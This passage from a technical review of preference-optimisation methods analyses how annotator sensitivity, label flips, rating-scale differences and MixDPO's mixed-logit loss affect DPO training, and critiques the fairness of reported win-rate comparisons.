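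In practice nobody knows λ in advance. Liu, Lu and Sun estimate it from annotators' characteristics, using the λ(x) model described earlier. With the sensitivities held fixed, finding the reward weights is an ordinary convex problem, and the same is true the other way round, so their algorithm alternates between small improvements to each. They fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, with features such as age, education, religion and familiarity with language models. These are some of the estimated differences in λ from the baseline groups:

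| Annotator characteristic | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55–64 | 0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | 0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 |
| Never married | 0.130 | 0.126 to 0.134 |
| Fluent in English | 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
| Unsure whether they have used a language model | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 |

Liu, Lu and Sun interpret a higher coefficient as greater rationality, but it may only mean that an annotator's tastes are closer to the shared reward function. The table therefore doesn't show that people who never married choose more rationally. The narrow intervals don't rule out this other explanation, because they are calculated on the assumption that the model is correct.

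A single λ per person may also be too simple. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that someone can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less reliable on others, and mention models in which λ varies with the type of context. These models need more labels from each person. Splitting one person's 200 labels evenly over ten kinds of prompt leaves 20 for each, which raises the standard error back to 0.50.

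### Low sensitivity and random flips

An annotator might also choose the worse response for reasons unrelated to how close the two are, such as clicking the wrong button or not reading. The usual model for this says that the annotator forms a preference as in the Bradley–Terry model and then records the opposite one with probability ε, the flip rate. With a sensitivity of 1, the better response wins with probability

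(1 − ε)σ(Δr) + εσ(−Δr).

The table compares an annotator who has λ = 0.5 and never flips a label with one who has λ = 1 and a flip rate of 23.5%:

| Reward gap | Low sensitivity (λ = 0.5) | Random flips (ε = 23.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 56% |
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 73% | 70% |
| 5 | 92% | 76% |
| 10 | 99% | 76% |

On close pairs they are practically the same person. On easy pairs the low-sensitivity annotator becomes nearly perfect, while the other still gets almost a quarter wrong. A few very easy comparisons in each annotator's batch would therefore do more to separate the two explanations than many hard ones. (Both can be true of the same person, and a model could include both λ_j and ε_j.)

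Choosing the wrong model matters most when an annotator seems to get a clear pair wrong. Suppose an annotator picks "Jacob Zuma" and the model in training favours the Ramaphosa answer with βh = 5. This is how hard the label pushes the model towards Zuma, as a share of the maximum push in ordinary DPO, along with the push for a pair on which the model is less sure:

| Loss | Model favours the other response by 1 | By 5 |
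|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 73% | 99% |
| λ = 0.5 | 31% | 46% |
| ε = 23.5% | 28% | 1.5% |

The low-sensitivity loss halves the maximum push but still treats the choice as strong evidence that the gap is smaller than the model's estimate. Under the flip model, the label is almost certainly a mistake, so it has almost no effect on training.

That is what a developer wants if the annotator misclicked. But if the annotator is right and the model is wrong, the flip model weakens the correction. In the earlier example, where the annotator correctly chose Ramaphosa but the model favoured Zuma with h = −20, ordinary DPO pushes at 88% of its maximum. A flip rate of 23.5% cuts this to 19%, while λ = 0.5 cuts it to 37%.

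### Estimating flip rates from annotators' labels

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate a flip rate for each annotator during training. Let p be the model's current probability for the recorded choice and η_k the reliability of annotator k, which is one minus the flip rate. The method first works out the probability that the label is correct:

w = pη_k / (pη_k + (1 − p)(1 − η_k)).

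It then trains on the recorded choice with weight w and on the opposite choice with weight 1 − w, and moves η_k towards the average w of that annotator's labels. When training starts, p is one half and w equals η_k, so all of an annotator's labels count equally. Later, a confident model can reverse a label. In the Zuma example above, where the flip rate is 23.5%, w is 0.02.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, also estimate error rates, but from the votes alone, before training the language model. Each pair has an unknown true label: "first better", "second better" or "tie". For each true label, the method estimates how often each annotator reports each of the three labels. It alternates between estimating the true labels and updating these error rates, then drops the pairs it estimates to be ties. DPO trains on the rest,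 with more weight on pairs where reliable annotators agree.

Both groups tested their methods on MultiPref, whose 227 annotators made about 184 comparisons each on average. These are length-controlled win rates:

| Method | Model | Ordinary DPO | With estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Cao and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 28.8% | 31.8% |
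| Huang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.8% | 52.0% |

The gains are fairly consistent, but they may not come from telling annotators apart. Cao and colleagues got a larger gain, from 28.5% to 35.5%, with Mistral on a dataset without annotator identities, where they treated all labels as coming from one virtual annotator. They used a starting reliability of 0.9 for that result, and at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 the win rate was only about 31%. A run on MultiPref with a single shared flip rate would show what the individual rates add.

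Most of the benefit of Huang and colleagues' method comes from the estimated labels. Without the extra weighting, the Llama win rate was still 37.5%. Estimating the labels also raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%, so DPO trained on about 7,400 pairs instead of 9,200. Dropping contested pairs may explain some of the benefit, but removing the pairs on which annotators reported the least confidence gave a lower win rate, 36.1%, which suggests that it doesn't explain all of it. The weighting is mild, since an evenly split pair keeps 57% of the weight of a unanimous one.

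HelpSteer2 has no annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of votes as if it were one annotator. The Llama win rate still rose from 28.8% to 31.8%. If the method works about as well without annotator identities, individual reliability probably doesn't account for most of the improvement.

Neither method estimates sensitivity, and a flip rate is a poor substitute for it. Someone with λ = 0.5 who never flips a label would get an estimated flip rate of 23.5% from pairs with a gap of 1, but only 7% from pairs with a gap of 5. The estimate therefore depends on which pairs the person received. A flip rate also cannot describe the careful annotator with λ = 2, who picks the better response 88% of the time at a gap of 1, because the highest rate the flip model can produce at that gap, with no flips at all, is 73%.

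Cao and colleagues prove that their updates recover the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities are already correct. They also add known amounts of random noise to copies of a dataset, and the estimates follow the true values closely. This is reassuring, but the test uses only the kind of error that the algorithm assumes.

### Judging one label at a time

A flip rate describes an annotator's labels on average. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) instead gives each comparison its own reliability weight between 0 (reversed) and 1 (trusted). A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the model contradicts the label by more than a set amount. The method, RW-DPO, estimates which labels are flips without using the annotators' identities. If it used one weight per annotator, its likelihood would be the same as that of Crowd-BT, a 2013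 model of paired comparisons by crowd workers. RE-PO also builds on Crowd-BT.

There is a limit to how well this can work, because a single label can't show whether it was flipped when the two responses have similar rewards. Suppose we know the true reward gap Δr, and the label is equally likely to be trustworthy or reversed. Luo and colleagues show that the best possible guess about which it is will be wrong with probability σ(−|Δr|), which is 27% for a gap of 1 and 0.7% for a gap of 5. Finding every flip among n comparisons requires gaps of at least about log n, or roughly 10 for 20,000 comparisons.

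They tested RW-DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 19,852 comparisons, after reversing some labels at random. The table gives win rates against a model trained with DPO on the original labels:

| Labels reversed | DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO impressively performs no worse as the labels get noisier, but finding the reversed labels can't fully explain this, because it flagged only 30–31% of them, along with 11–13% of the others. PLC-DPO did equally well, averaging 54.0% against RW-DPO's 54.1% over the three noisy settings, even though its corrections fell on reversed labels no more often than chance. Both methods may help mainly by limiting the influence of labels that conflict with the model's predictions.

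### Stretched and compressed rating scales

People who give numerical ratings differ in another way. On a scale from 0 to 100, one person might rate nearly everything between 60 and 80 while another uses the full range. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models the score that rater j gives a response as

score = a_j · r + c_j + noise,

where r is the output of a shared reward model. The slope a_j is how many points the rater gives for one unit of reward, and c_j is the rater's baseline. These numbers describe how someone uses the scale, which is neither a sensitivity nor a flip rate.

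A rater with few scores gives an unreliable slope, so Raj pulls each estimate towards the population average. The rater's own estimate gets a weight of

τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is the variance of true slopes between people and V is the sampling variance of this person's estimate. The same trick, known as shrinkage, would suit estimates of λ_j. If true sensitivities had a standard deviation of 0.5, an annotator with 20 labels would end up about halfway between their own estimate and the average, and one with 200 labels would keep 91% of their own. It would also help with the lowest reliability scores that Huang and colleagues found in MultiPref, which they trace mainly to annotators with very few labels.

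For 1,394 PRISM raters, shrinkage reduced the typical error in predicting held-out scores from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.58%. Fitting each rater separately without shrinkage gave an error of 23.7. Most of the gain came from the raters' baselines, which cancel out when comparing two scores from the same person. Accuracy in predicting which response a rater preferred stayed at 68.3%, because stretching or shifting a rater's scale doesn't change the order of the scores.

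Slopes could still help in estimating sensitivities. If s_j is the size of rater j's noise in points, the rater's choices depend on the ratio of slope to noise, a_j/s_j. Someone with a slope of 20 and noise of 20 chooses as consistently as someone with a slope of 10 and noise of 10. Raj uses one noise variance for everyone, but researchers could estimate s_j from how far each person's scores stray from the fitted line.

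Raj also checked whether demographics could replace individual fits. Of six characteristics tested against the slopes and baselines, only gender had a clear effect, and it explained just 1.8% of the variation in baselines. This result is about how people use the scale, so it doesn't contradict the sensitivity estimates of Liu, Lu and Sun from the same dataset. It suggests that people of the same age, education and region can still use the scale very differently.

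### When a consistent minority looks unreliable

All the methods here that estimate reliability measure it by agreement, either with other annotators or with a model trained on everyone's labels. So an annotator with unusual tastes will look unreliable, even if their choices are perfectly consistent.

Suppose that 80% of annotators prefer the efficiency response on job screening by a reward margin of 2, while 20% prefer the fairness response by 2. Everyone prefers the Ramaphosa answer by 2, everyone has λ = 1, and the dataset has as many factual pairs as contested ones. People in the minority choose the majority's favourite 88% of the time on the factual pairs and 12% of the time on the contested ones, or 50% overall. A model with shared rewards can fit this by giving them a flip rate of one half or a sensitivity of zero. Their labels then have no effect on the learned rewards, even on the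 factual pairs, where they are as reliable as anyone else's.

On the contested pairs, the fitted gap becomes 2 in favour of efficiency, which is the majority's view. The average gap across people is 1.2, and ordinary pooled DPO would fit about 1.0, so estimating reliability moves the model further from the average reward. If the minority disagreed on every pair, RE-PO would estimate their flip rate at 100% and count each of their votes for fairness as a vote for efficiency.

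This is a realistic worry for MultiPref, where most disagreement seems to come from taste and different readings of the prompt. Cao and colleagues write that annotators who are "systematically inconsistent with the model's evolving preferences" get lower scores, and they treat these annotators as noisy. They find the same tail of low scores with several starting values and two base models, but a consistent minority would also produce such a tail. Higher win rates don't show that these annotators are noisy either, because a single judge model decides which response wins.

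Huang and colleagues offer a partial reply, that their latent "true preference" is meant as a statistical summary of conflicting views, not as the one correct answer. Their method also drops many contested pairs, so it sometimes favors neither response where RE-PO would favor one. But for the pairs it keeps, the summary still gives less weight to annotators who often disagree with the others, which was the objection.

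Luo and colleagues' guarantees for RW-DPO require the first DPO fit to point roughly in the right direction. They warn that this can fail when flips depend on features of the responses. A minority that always prefers shorter answers would produce flips of this kind. In simulations with flips that depended on response features, the error in the estimated direction was 0.566 for RW-DPO and 0.591 for DPO, compared with 0.153 when the labels were correct.

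Liu, Shi and Sun argue that researchers must first decide what to estimate, such as an average or a separate reward for each group. They write that variation between users in PRISM is "a scientific signal rather than a nuisance". Models with personal reward functions can represent this variation, but they need enough labels from each person to estimate both that person's tastes and the noise in their labels.

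Asking people to judge the same pairs twice would help distinguish annotators with minority preferences from those who click at random. In the example, someone in the minority would repeat their choice on a contested pair 79% of the time, as often as someone in the majority, while a person clicking at random would repeat it half the time. Two members of the minority would also agree with each other on 79% of contested pairs, so researchers could check, without collecting new data, whether the low-scoring annotators in MultiPref agree among themselves more often than chance.

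## Drawing β from a learned distribution

Developers need a record of who made each comparison to give each annotator a coefficient. Without that record, they can still assume that sensitivity varies and average over the variation. If everyone shares the same rewards but λ differs from one choice to the next, the coefficient β = λb that gives the intended KL penalty b also differs. The probability of a recorded choice is then the average of σ(βh) over the distribution of β. Imai and colleagues use this average in MixDPO, which learns the distribution along with the language model.

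### Mixed logit

The averaging comes from a standard model in economics called mixed logit. In ordinary logit, all travellers choosing between two routes put the same weights on time and cost. In mixed logit the weights w follow a distribution, and the probability of choosing the first route is

the average of σ(w · (x₁ − x₂)) over w,

where x₁ and x₂ list the times and costs of the two routes. In a textbook chapter on the model, Train traces its first use to studies of car demand in 1980 and says that it became fully practical only when computers could simulate the average.

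McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that, under mild conditions, mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model arbitrarily closely. Imai and colleagues cite this result to support their approach, but the theorem assumes that the analyst can choose the features and the distribution of all their weights. McFadden and Train add that the theorem doesn't show how to choose them in practice, and that the data may not identify the resulting model. Fiebig and colleagues complain that practitioners often misread the theorem as covering any mixed logit with normally distributed weights.

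MixDPO is much narrower than the models in the theorem because it has only one feature, the margin h, and one positive weight, β. A positive β can make a preference sharper or blurrier but can't reverse it, so MixDPO can't represent a population in which some people favour the efficiency response on job screening and others favour the fairness response. Imai and colleagues acknowledge this and say their model covers differences in how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is.

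### The MixDPO loss

For one recorded choice, the loss is

−log E[σ(βh)],

where E is the average over the distribution of β. There are two versions, which use different distributions.

In the log-normal version, β = exp(μ + sε), where ε is a standard normal random number and training adjusts μ and s. This average has no simple formula, so the method draws 16 values of β at each update and averages σ(βh) over them. (Imai and colleagues call the resulting gradients unbiased. The logarithm of a sample average is in fact slightly biased, but with their starting values and h = 20 this changes the expected loss by less than 0.001.)

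The Gamma version has a shape k and a rate ν, which the authors write as λ. The mean of β is k/ν. For positive h, we can expand the logistic function as

σ(βh) = 1 − e^(−βh) + e^(−2βh) − e^(−3βh) + …

Under the Gamma distribution, the average of e^(−nβh) is (ν/(ν + nh))^k. Averaging term by term gives

E[σ(βh)] = 1 − (ν/(ν + h))^k + (ν/(ν + 2h))^k − (ν/(ν + 3h))^k + …

For negative h, the probability is 1 minus the value at |h|.

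Training starts from k = 2 and ν = 16.7. At h = 20, the series begins 1 − 0.207 + 0.087 − 0.047 + 0.030 and sums to an average probability of about 0.85. Fixing β at the distribution's mean, 0.12, gives σ(2.4) ≈ 0.92. The average is lower because the logistic curve flattens as βh increases. For example, if β is equally likely to be 0.04 or 0.20, the two probabilities are 0.69 and 0.98, which average 0.84. The log-normal version, which starts from μ = −2.3 and s = 0.6, gives about 0.87.

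Imai and colleagues chose these starting values to match the β of 0.1 in their DPO baseline. The log-normal distribution has a median of 0.1, but both distributions have a mean of 0.12.

### Which labels lose influence

Write F(h) for E[σ(βh)]. The push on a pair, meaning how strongly one recorded choice raises h, is F′(h)/F(h). The derivative of σ(βh) with respect to h is βσ(βh)σ(−βh), so

push = E[βσ(βh)σ(−βh)] / E[σ(βh)].

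At h = 0, both logistic terms equal ½, so the push is E[β]/2, the same as in DPO with β set to the mean.

When h is not zero, the formula is a weighted average of DPO's push, βσ(−βh), with more weight on values of β that make the recorded choice likelier. Suppose h = −20, so the model strongly favors the response the label rejects. The recorded choice then has a probability of 40% if β is 0.02 but only 0.2% if β is 0.3. Small values of β therefore dominate the average, which makes the overall push weak.

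As h falls further, the Gamma version's probability for the recorded choice shrinks in proportion to |h|^(−k), so the push approaches k/|h| and eventually disappears. DPO's push rises towards β and stays there. The table compares the two at the Gamma version's starting values:

| Margin h | Push, DPO with β = 0.12 | Push, Gamma version |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.120 | 0.029 |
| −20 | 0.110 | 0.050 |
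| 0 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.053 | 0.051 |
| 20 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 50 | 0.0003 | 0.0015 |

The log-normal version behaves similarly if we compute its average exactly. But with an average estimated from 16 samples, the push can't fall below the smallest sampled β, typically about 0.035 at the starting values.

Other researchers have tried to produce this fading deliberately. *ROPO* (2024) argues that DPO may amplify noise because its gradient grows as the model gives a label less probability. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) call a loss "redescending" if a flipped label's influence goes to zero as the model's probability for that label does. They prove that under DPO this influence tends to a non-zero constant. Their loss, Hölder-DPO, multiplies DPO's gradient by a power of σ(βh), so the influence of a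 contradicted label shrinks exponentially as h falls. The Gamma version's gradient shrinks much more slowly, and at h = −50 it is still a quarter of DPO's.

Imai and colleagues write that MixDPO "automatically downweights ambiguous or weakly expressed preferences while preserving strong signals". The table doesn't support the first half of this claim. On a pair with a margin near zero, MixDPO pushes as hard as DPO. Compared with DPO, it reduces the push more at h = 20 than at h = 2, and it pushes harder than DPO on clear pairs only when h passes the low twenties. Labels lose the most influence when the model strongly favors the other response.

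Many of those labels will come from noisy annotators, so the claim may hold indirectly. But in the earlier example, where the annotator correctly chose Ramaphosa and the model favoured Zuma with h = −20, the Gamma version corrects the model less than half as strongly as DPO does with the same mean β.

### One distribution for all pairs is one link function

F is an increasing curve from 0 to 1 with F(−h) = 1 − F(h), and it is the same for every pair. MixDPO is therefore DPO with a different link function. If two pairs have the same margin, MixDPO predicts the same probability for both and weights their gradients equally, regardless of annotator or prompt. Khorasani and colleagues contrast this population-level distribution with their own method, which gives each prompt its own scale.

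The new curve still changes what the model learns. With many labels per pair, training ends where F(h) equals the share of annotators who chose the response:

| Share choosing the response | Final margin, DPO with β = 0.12 | Final margin, Gamma version |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 75% | 9.2 | 10.7 |
| 95% | 25 | 49 |
| 99% | 38 | 133 |

If 95% of people agree about South Africa's president and 55% agree about job screening, the Gamma version doubles the margin on the first pair and leaves the second unchanged. This fits the paper's phrase about preserving strong signals, but it also moves the model much further from the reference model where people are nearly unanimous.

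The larger margins can be correct. In the earlier population, half the annotators had λ = 0.5 and half had λ = 4, and no single β could produce the intended margins of 10 and 30 for reward gaps of 1 and 3. A mixture in which β is 0.05 or 0.4 with equal probability produces both margins exactly, because it matches how the annotators' choices arose. So if people share the same rewards and differ only in sensitivity, the right distribution corrects an error that tuning a single β can't. But the log-normal and Gamma families each have a single peak, so they can only approximate a population with two distinct groups.

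Random label flips can produce the same kind of curve as differences in sensitivity. Reversing a label with probability ε is the same as replacing the choice by a coin toss with probability 2ε, and a coin toss is a choice with β = 0. The flip model is therefore also a mixture over β. If MixDPO learns a wide distribution, it could be because some people are less sensitive than others, or because everyone occasionally clicks the wrong button.

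*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) goes further and lets the link function be any increasing curve, fitted together with the model. Rich enough comparisons among three or more responses to the same prompt determine the margins up to a common scale, because the margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus that of B over C. The wrong curve will usually break this rule somewhere. When a prompt has only one pair, as most do in HelpSteer3, the rule does not constrain the curve. A flexible enough model can then match the observed choices under DPO's curve, MixDPO's or any other, by setting each h to whatever value the curve requires.

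### One draw per comparison or one per person

Economists usually fit mixed logit to several choices from each person. They assume that a person keeps the same weights throughout, so one draw covers all of that person's choices. Applied to β, the probability of a sequence of choices would be

E[σ(βh₁) · σ(βh₂) · σ(βh₃) · …].

MixDPO instead takes a separate average for each comparison and multiplies the results:

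E[σ(βh₁)] · E[σ(βh₂)] · E[σ(βh₃)] · …

Drawing a new β for each comparison treats every comparison as if a different person had made it. Suppose the same population, half with a sensitivity of 0.5 and half with 4, judges ten pairs each, all with a reward gap of 1. If each person keeps one β, 42% of annotators choose the better response all ten times, compared with 11% if β is redrawn for each comparison. The first figure is higher because the half with a sensitivity of 4 rarely makes a mistake, and anyone who gets all ten right has a 99% chance of belonging to that half. Repeated choices can therefore show who is decisive, if people share the same rewards, but MixDPO's loss discards this information even when the dataset records annotators' identities, as PRISM does.

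The distribution is also much easier to estimate when each person makes several choices. Fiebig and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, with one choice per person, the likelihood of a mixed logit model is extremely flat, so very different distributions fit the data almost equally well.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, study the problem for a single pair of responses without assuming a logistic curve. They prove that anonymous choices reveal the share of people who choose each response, but not whether disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. Asking the same annotator twice does reveal this. In the population above, people choose the better response 80% of the time when the gap is 1. Two different people disagree 32% of the time, while one person asked twice gives different answers 25% of the time. If everyone had the same sensitivity,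 both rates would be 32%. Saravanan and colleagues show that the difference between the rates measures lasting variation between people, although that variation can come from taste as well as sensitivity.

Even then, individual estimates can remain weak. Lenk, in *A comparison of generalized multinomial logit (GMNL) and latent class approaches*, points out that when tastes also vary, an analyst can swap two people's scales and adjust their taste weights to compensate, without changing the distribution of scales or the fit to the choices.

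### What fixes the mean of β

If the model is flexible, the choices alone can't determine the mean of β, just as they can't determine the fixed β in DPO. Fiebig and colleagues avoid the same ambiguity by fixing the average scale at 1. MixDPO trains the mean together with the model, without a similar constraint.

β can be written as m·u, where m is its mean and u has a mean of 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to log m is −h times the push, where h is the margin. Each recorded choice therefore raises m if the model already favours the chosen response and lowers it if the model favours the other one. Imai and colleagues make one pass through the data, so each margin comes from a model that hasn't yet trained on that pair. As a result, m rises when the model's predictions are too cautious and falls when they are too confident.

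This is a reasonable way to calibrate predictions, but it has little to do with the KL penalty a developer wants. Over several passes, the model would memorise labels and most margins would become positive, which would keep pushing m up. The final value of m would depend on its starting value, the learning rates and the length of training. Khorasani and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained prompt scales jointly with the model, and the scales gathered near their upper limit.

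A developer could instead fix the mean at a chosen value and learn only the spread. Kallus limits the model's average divergence from the reference and rescales the learned margins until the model meets that limit. Either way, the developer sets the scale by deciding how far the model should move, rather than learning it from the comparisons.

### Win rates on three datasets

Imai and colleagues tested MixDPO on PRISM, Community Alignment and Anthropic HH. The first two have many prompts about contested values and large, varied groups of annotators (over 1,500 for PRISM and 3,196 for Community Alignment before filtering to English examples). HH had about 115 annotators and mainly covers helpfulness and harmlessness, so the researchers treat it as a more uniform control. They trained Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B on about 55,000 comparisons from each dataset. GPT-4-Turbo then compared each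 trained model's responses to 425 test prompts with the same model's responses before preference training.

These are the win rates in the main table, where an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from DPO:

| Dataset and model | DPO | Log-normal version | Gamma version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia | 51.1% | 59.6%* | 62.3%* |
| PRISM, Llama | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6%* |
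| Community Alignment, Llama | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| HH, Pythia | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2%* |
| HH, Llama | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9%* |

The 11.2-point gain in the abstract is the Gamma version's lead over DPO on PRISM with Pythia. All the significant gains are with Pythia. The log-normal version never scores below DPO in this table, and it takes 2% more training time, compared with 10% for the Gamma version.

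However, the appendix gives different results for what should be the same runs. On PRISM with Pythia, DPO scores 51.09% in the main table and 58.67% in the appendix. The Gamma version scores 64.00% in the appendix, so its lead over DPO shrinks from 11.2 points to 5.3, and the log-normal version's lead shrinks from 8.5 to 2.3. On HH with Pythia, the log-normal version goes from 2.4 points above DPO to 4.3 below it. DPO's score on Community Alignment with Llama changes the most, from 70.7% to 60.6%.

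The paper doesn't explain the differences. Most of the appendix figures match whole numbers of wins out of about 300, so the two tables may use different test prompts. A win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.4 points with 425 prompts and about 2.9 with 300. The 7.6-point change in one baseline is large compared with either error, and I would give the 11.2-point gain little weight until someone explains that change.

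The comparison also slightly favours MixDPO. Its learning rate for the distribution of β was chosen from three values, with 10⁻⁴ selected because it gave good win rates, while DPO used β = 0.1 throughout.

### Margins within subgroups

Aggregate win rates can hide poor results for small groups, which is one of the main concerns in the MixDPO paper. With DPO, annotators from education groups that contributed fewer comparisons tended to have smaller preference margins (differences in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses). On PRISM with Pythia, both versions of MixDPO matched or raised DPO's average margin in every group examined, whether defined by age, gender, education, employment or type of conversation. The overall average margin rose whether it was taken over groups or over comparisons.

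These gains are hard to interpret because the two methods use different link functions. A predicted probability of 95% requires an h of 49 in the Gamma version at its starting values, but 29 in DPO with β = 0.1. A fairer test would compare the probabilities each method assigns to held-out choices under its own link function. Even if the fit improved for every group, the gap between small and large groups might not have narrowed.

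### Learned variances and the losses on HH

Imai and colleagues also propose using the variance of β to measure how much preference strength varies in a dataset. In their runs, this variance was generally highest on Community Alignment, lower on PRISM and lowest on HH, and the ordering was similar across four model families. They conclude that MixDPO learns a broad distribution when preferences are heterogeneous and approaches a fixed β when they aren't.

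But variance depends on the scale of β, which the choices don't determine. The variance of a Gamma distribution is its squared mean divided by k, so halving the mean while k stays the same cuts the variance by three quarters. On HH, the mean and the variance were both lower than on the other datasets. The relative spread, 1/√k, would be a better measure because it doesn't change when every β doubles.

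It's also unclear how far training could have moved the distribution. One pass over 55,000 comparisons in batches of 64 takes about 860 updates. If the distribution's parameters were trained with RMSProp, like the model, each update moved them by roughly the learning rate. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, a parameter could move by only about 0.1 over the whole pass. Moving μ by that much would change a typical β by about 10%.

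HH may not be uniform either. Fujisawa and colleagues cite reports that more than 25% of its feedback is inconsistent. If a quarter of the labels were flipped at random, the effect would be the same as choosing half of them by coin toss, and the best-fitting distribution of β would be very wide.

The Gamma version's win rates on HH also suggest that β did not collapse to near a single value. If it had, MixDPO would have become almost the same as DPO and should have scored about the same, but it scored 11 points below DPO with Pythia and 17 below with Llama. The drifting mean probably isn't the main cause of these low win rates, because a Gamma version with an untrained distribution also did badly on HH.

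One possible cause is truncation error. The paper computes the Gamma average using two Hurwitz zeta functions, each cut off after 1,000 terms. It reports an error of about 0.00002, but the error depends on the margin h. When h is small, the terms shrink so slowly that the missing ones matter. At h = 0.01, with k = 2 and ν = 16.7, the truncated series gives about 0.60 instead of 0.50. For nonzero margins within about 0.12 of zero, its slope has the wrong sign, so training would lower h when it should raise it. All margins start near zero, so many pairs could pass through this range.

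The paper describes no correction for the missing terms, though the code may include one. The error would also have affected PRISM, where the Gamma version did best, so it can't explain the losses on HH by itself. Evaluating the loss at a few small margins in the released code would show whether the problem is real.

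## Adaptive methods against a well-tuned fixed β

An adaptive method can beat DPO for reasons other than its varying sensitivity. Its average coefficient may suit the dataset better than the β researchers chose for DPO, or the researchers may have tried more settings for their own method than for DPO. Few published comparisons rule out both explanations, but several come close enough to be useful.

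### What a fair comparison needs

Adaptive methods should be compared with a well-tuned fixed β. *Pre-DPO* (2025), which proposes a different reference model for DPO, gives an example of a thorough search. The researchers tried seven values of β from 0.005 to 1.0, kept the two best settings and tested four learning rates with each. The search should include the learning rate because β also scales the updates, as Kruzhilov showed.

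A β that works in most runs can still fail badly in one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, used β = 0.05 in almost all of its runs. With that value, one 70-billion-parameter model ended its answers by counting "1, 2, 3" or repeating itself, so the researchers had to raise β to 0.2.

A comparison should also try a similar number of settings for each method. Liao and colleagues present β-DPO and ε-DPO as ways to reduce the work of tuning β, but both have hyperparameters of their own, such as the size of ε. If all the settings of two methods are equally good and their scores differ only through noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 3 settings will on average score about 0.8 points above the mean, and the best of 16 about 1.8 points above it. The method with 16 settings would then appear almost a point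 better because of noise alone.

A method that varies its coefficient between pairs should beat a control whose coefficients vary without carrying any information, such as the same values shuffled among the pairs. For a method that changes β over time, the equivalent control is a schedule fixed before training, which *LSC-DPO* (2026) includes. DPO should also get the same total compute as the adaptive method, and the evaluation metric shouldn't reward answers for being long.

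Finally, one training run per method isn't enough to compare methods. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tested 20 variants of DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five random seeds each. None was significantly better than plain DPO, which scored 49.76% ± 2.27. The paper estimates that changing the loss affects scores by about 1 point, compared with about 10 for the type of training and 50 for model size.

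Some variants may still be better than others. If 2.27 is the standard deviation between seeds and the variants are about as noisy, a variant would have to beat DPO by roughly 6 points to pass the study's strict significance test. Even with five seeds, the study could miss real gains of a point or two, and most of the comparisons below use only one seed.

### Judged coefficients and random ones

He and colleagues compared their judged coefficients (SP²DPO) with both a tuned β and random values. They trained DPO with β = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and they also trained models in which each pair had a random β between 0.03 and 0.3. Their default schedule combines three judges and three wordings of the instructions, and the alternatives use fewer of one or both. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

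| Model | Random β | DPO, best of 3 | Default judged schedule | Best judged schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 6.02% | 7.45% | 6.82% | 7.55% (of 13) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 39.35% | 41.08% | 41.02% | 42.15% (of 16) |
| Mistral-7B | not run | 32.57% | not run | 31.23% (of 9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.02% | 34.80% | 34.19% | 34.19% (of 16) |

The best-scoring schedule beats tuned DPO on two models, by 0.10 and 1.07 points. But He and colleagues selected it by its score on the test benchmark, from many more candidates than they tried for DPO. On Gemma, the 16 schedules average 41.08%, the same as tuned DPO, with a standard deviation of 0.64 points. With that mean and spread, the best of 16 scores would be about 42.2% by chance, so chance alone could explain the 1.07-point gain.

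On Llama, 14 of the 16 schedules scored below all three fixed β values. The default schedule, which was not chosen for its score, scored slightly below tuned DPO on all three models it was tested on.

They describe the default schedule as a way to avoid sweeping β for each model, but leaving β at 0.1 also avoids the sweep. Ordinary DPO with that value scored 7.45% on Qwen, 40.59% on Gemma and 34.80% on Llama, which beats the default schedule on two of the three models without the 540,000 ratings the schedule requires. A lower β might have done even better, since 0.1 was the lowest value in the sweep and the best on both Qwen and Llama.

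The ratings seem to contain some useful information, because the default schedule beat random coefficients on all three models, by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.2 points. However, each difference is about the size of the benchmark's sampling error, which is up to 1.7 points for a single score near 40%. Part of the advantage could also come from the average coefficient, which is 0.165 for the random values and may differ for the judged ones. Shuffling the judged values among the pairs, instead of drawing random ones, would have kept the average the same.

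### A distribution that nobody trained

Imai and colleagues included a useful control for MixDPO, in which β follows the starting distribution throughout and training never adjusts it. If learning the distribution matters, the learned version should do better. The appendix gives these win rates for the log-normal version, with the learned one at the learning rate they chose, 10⁻⁴:

| Dataset and model | DPO | Not learned | Learned |
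|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia | 58.67% | 63.50% | 61.00% |
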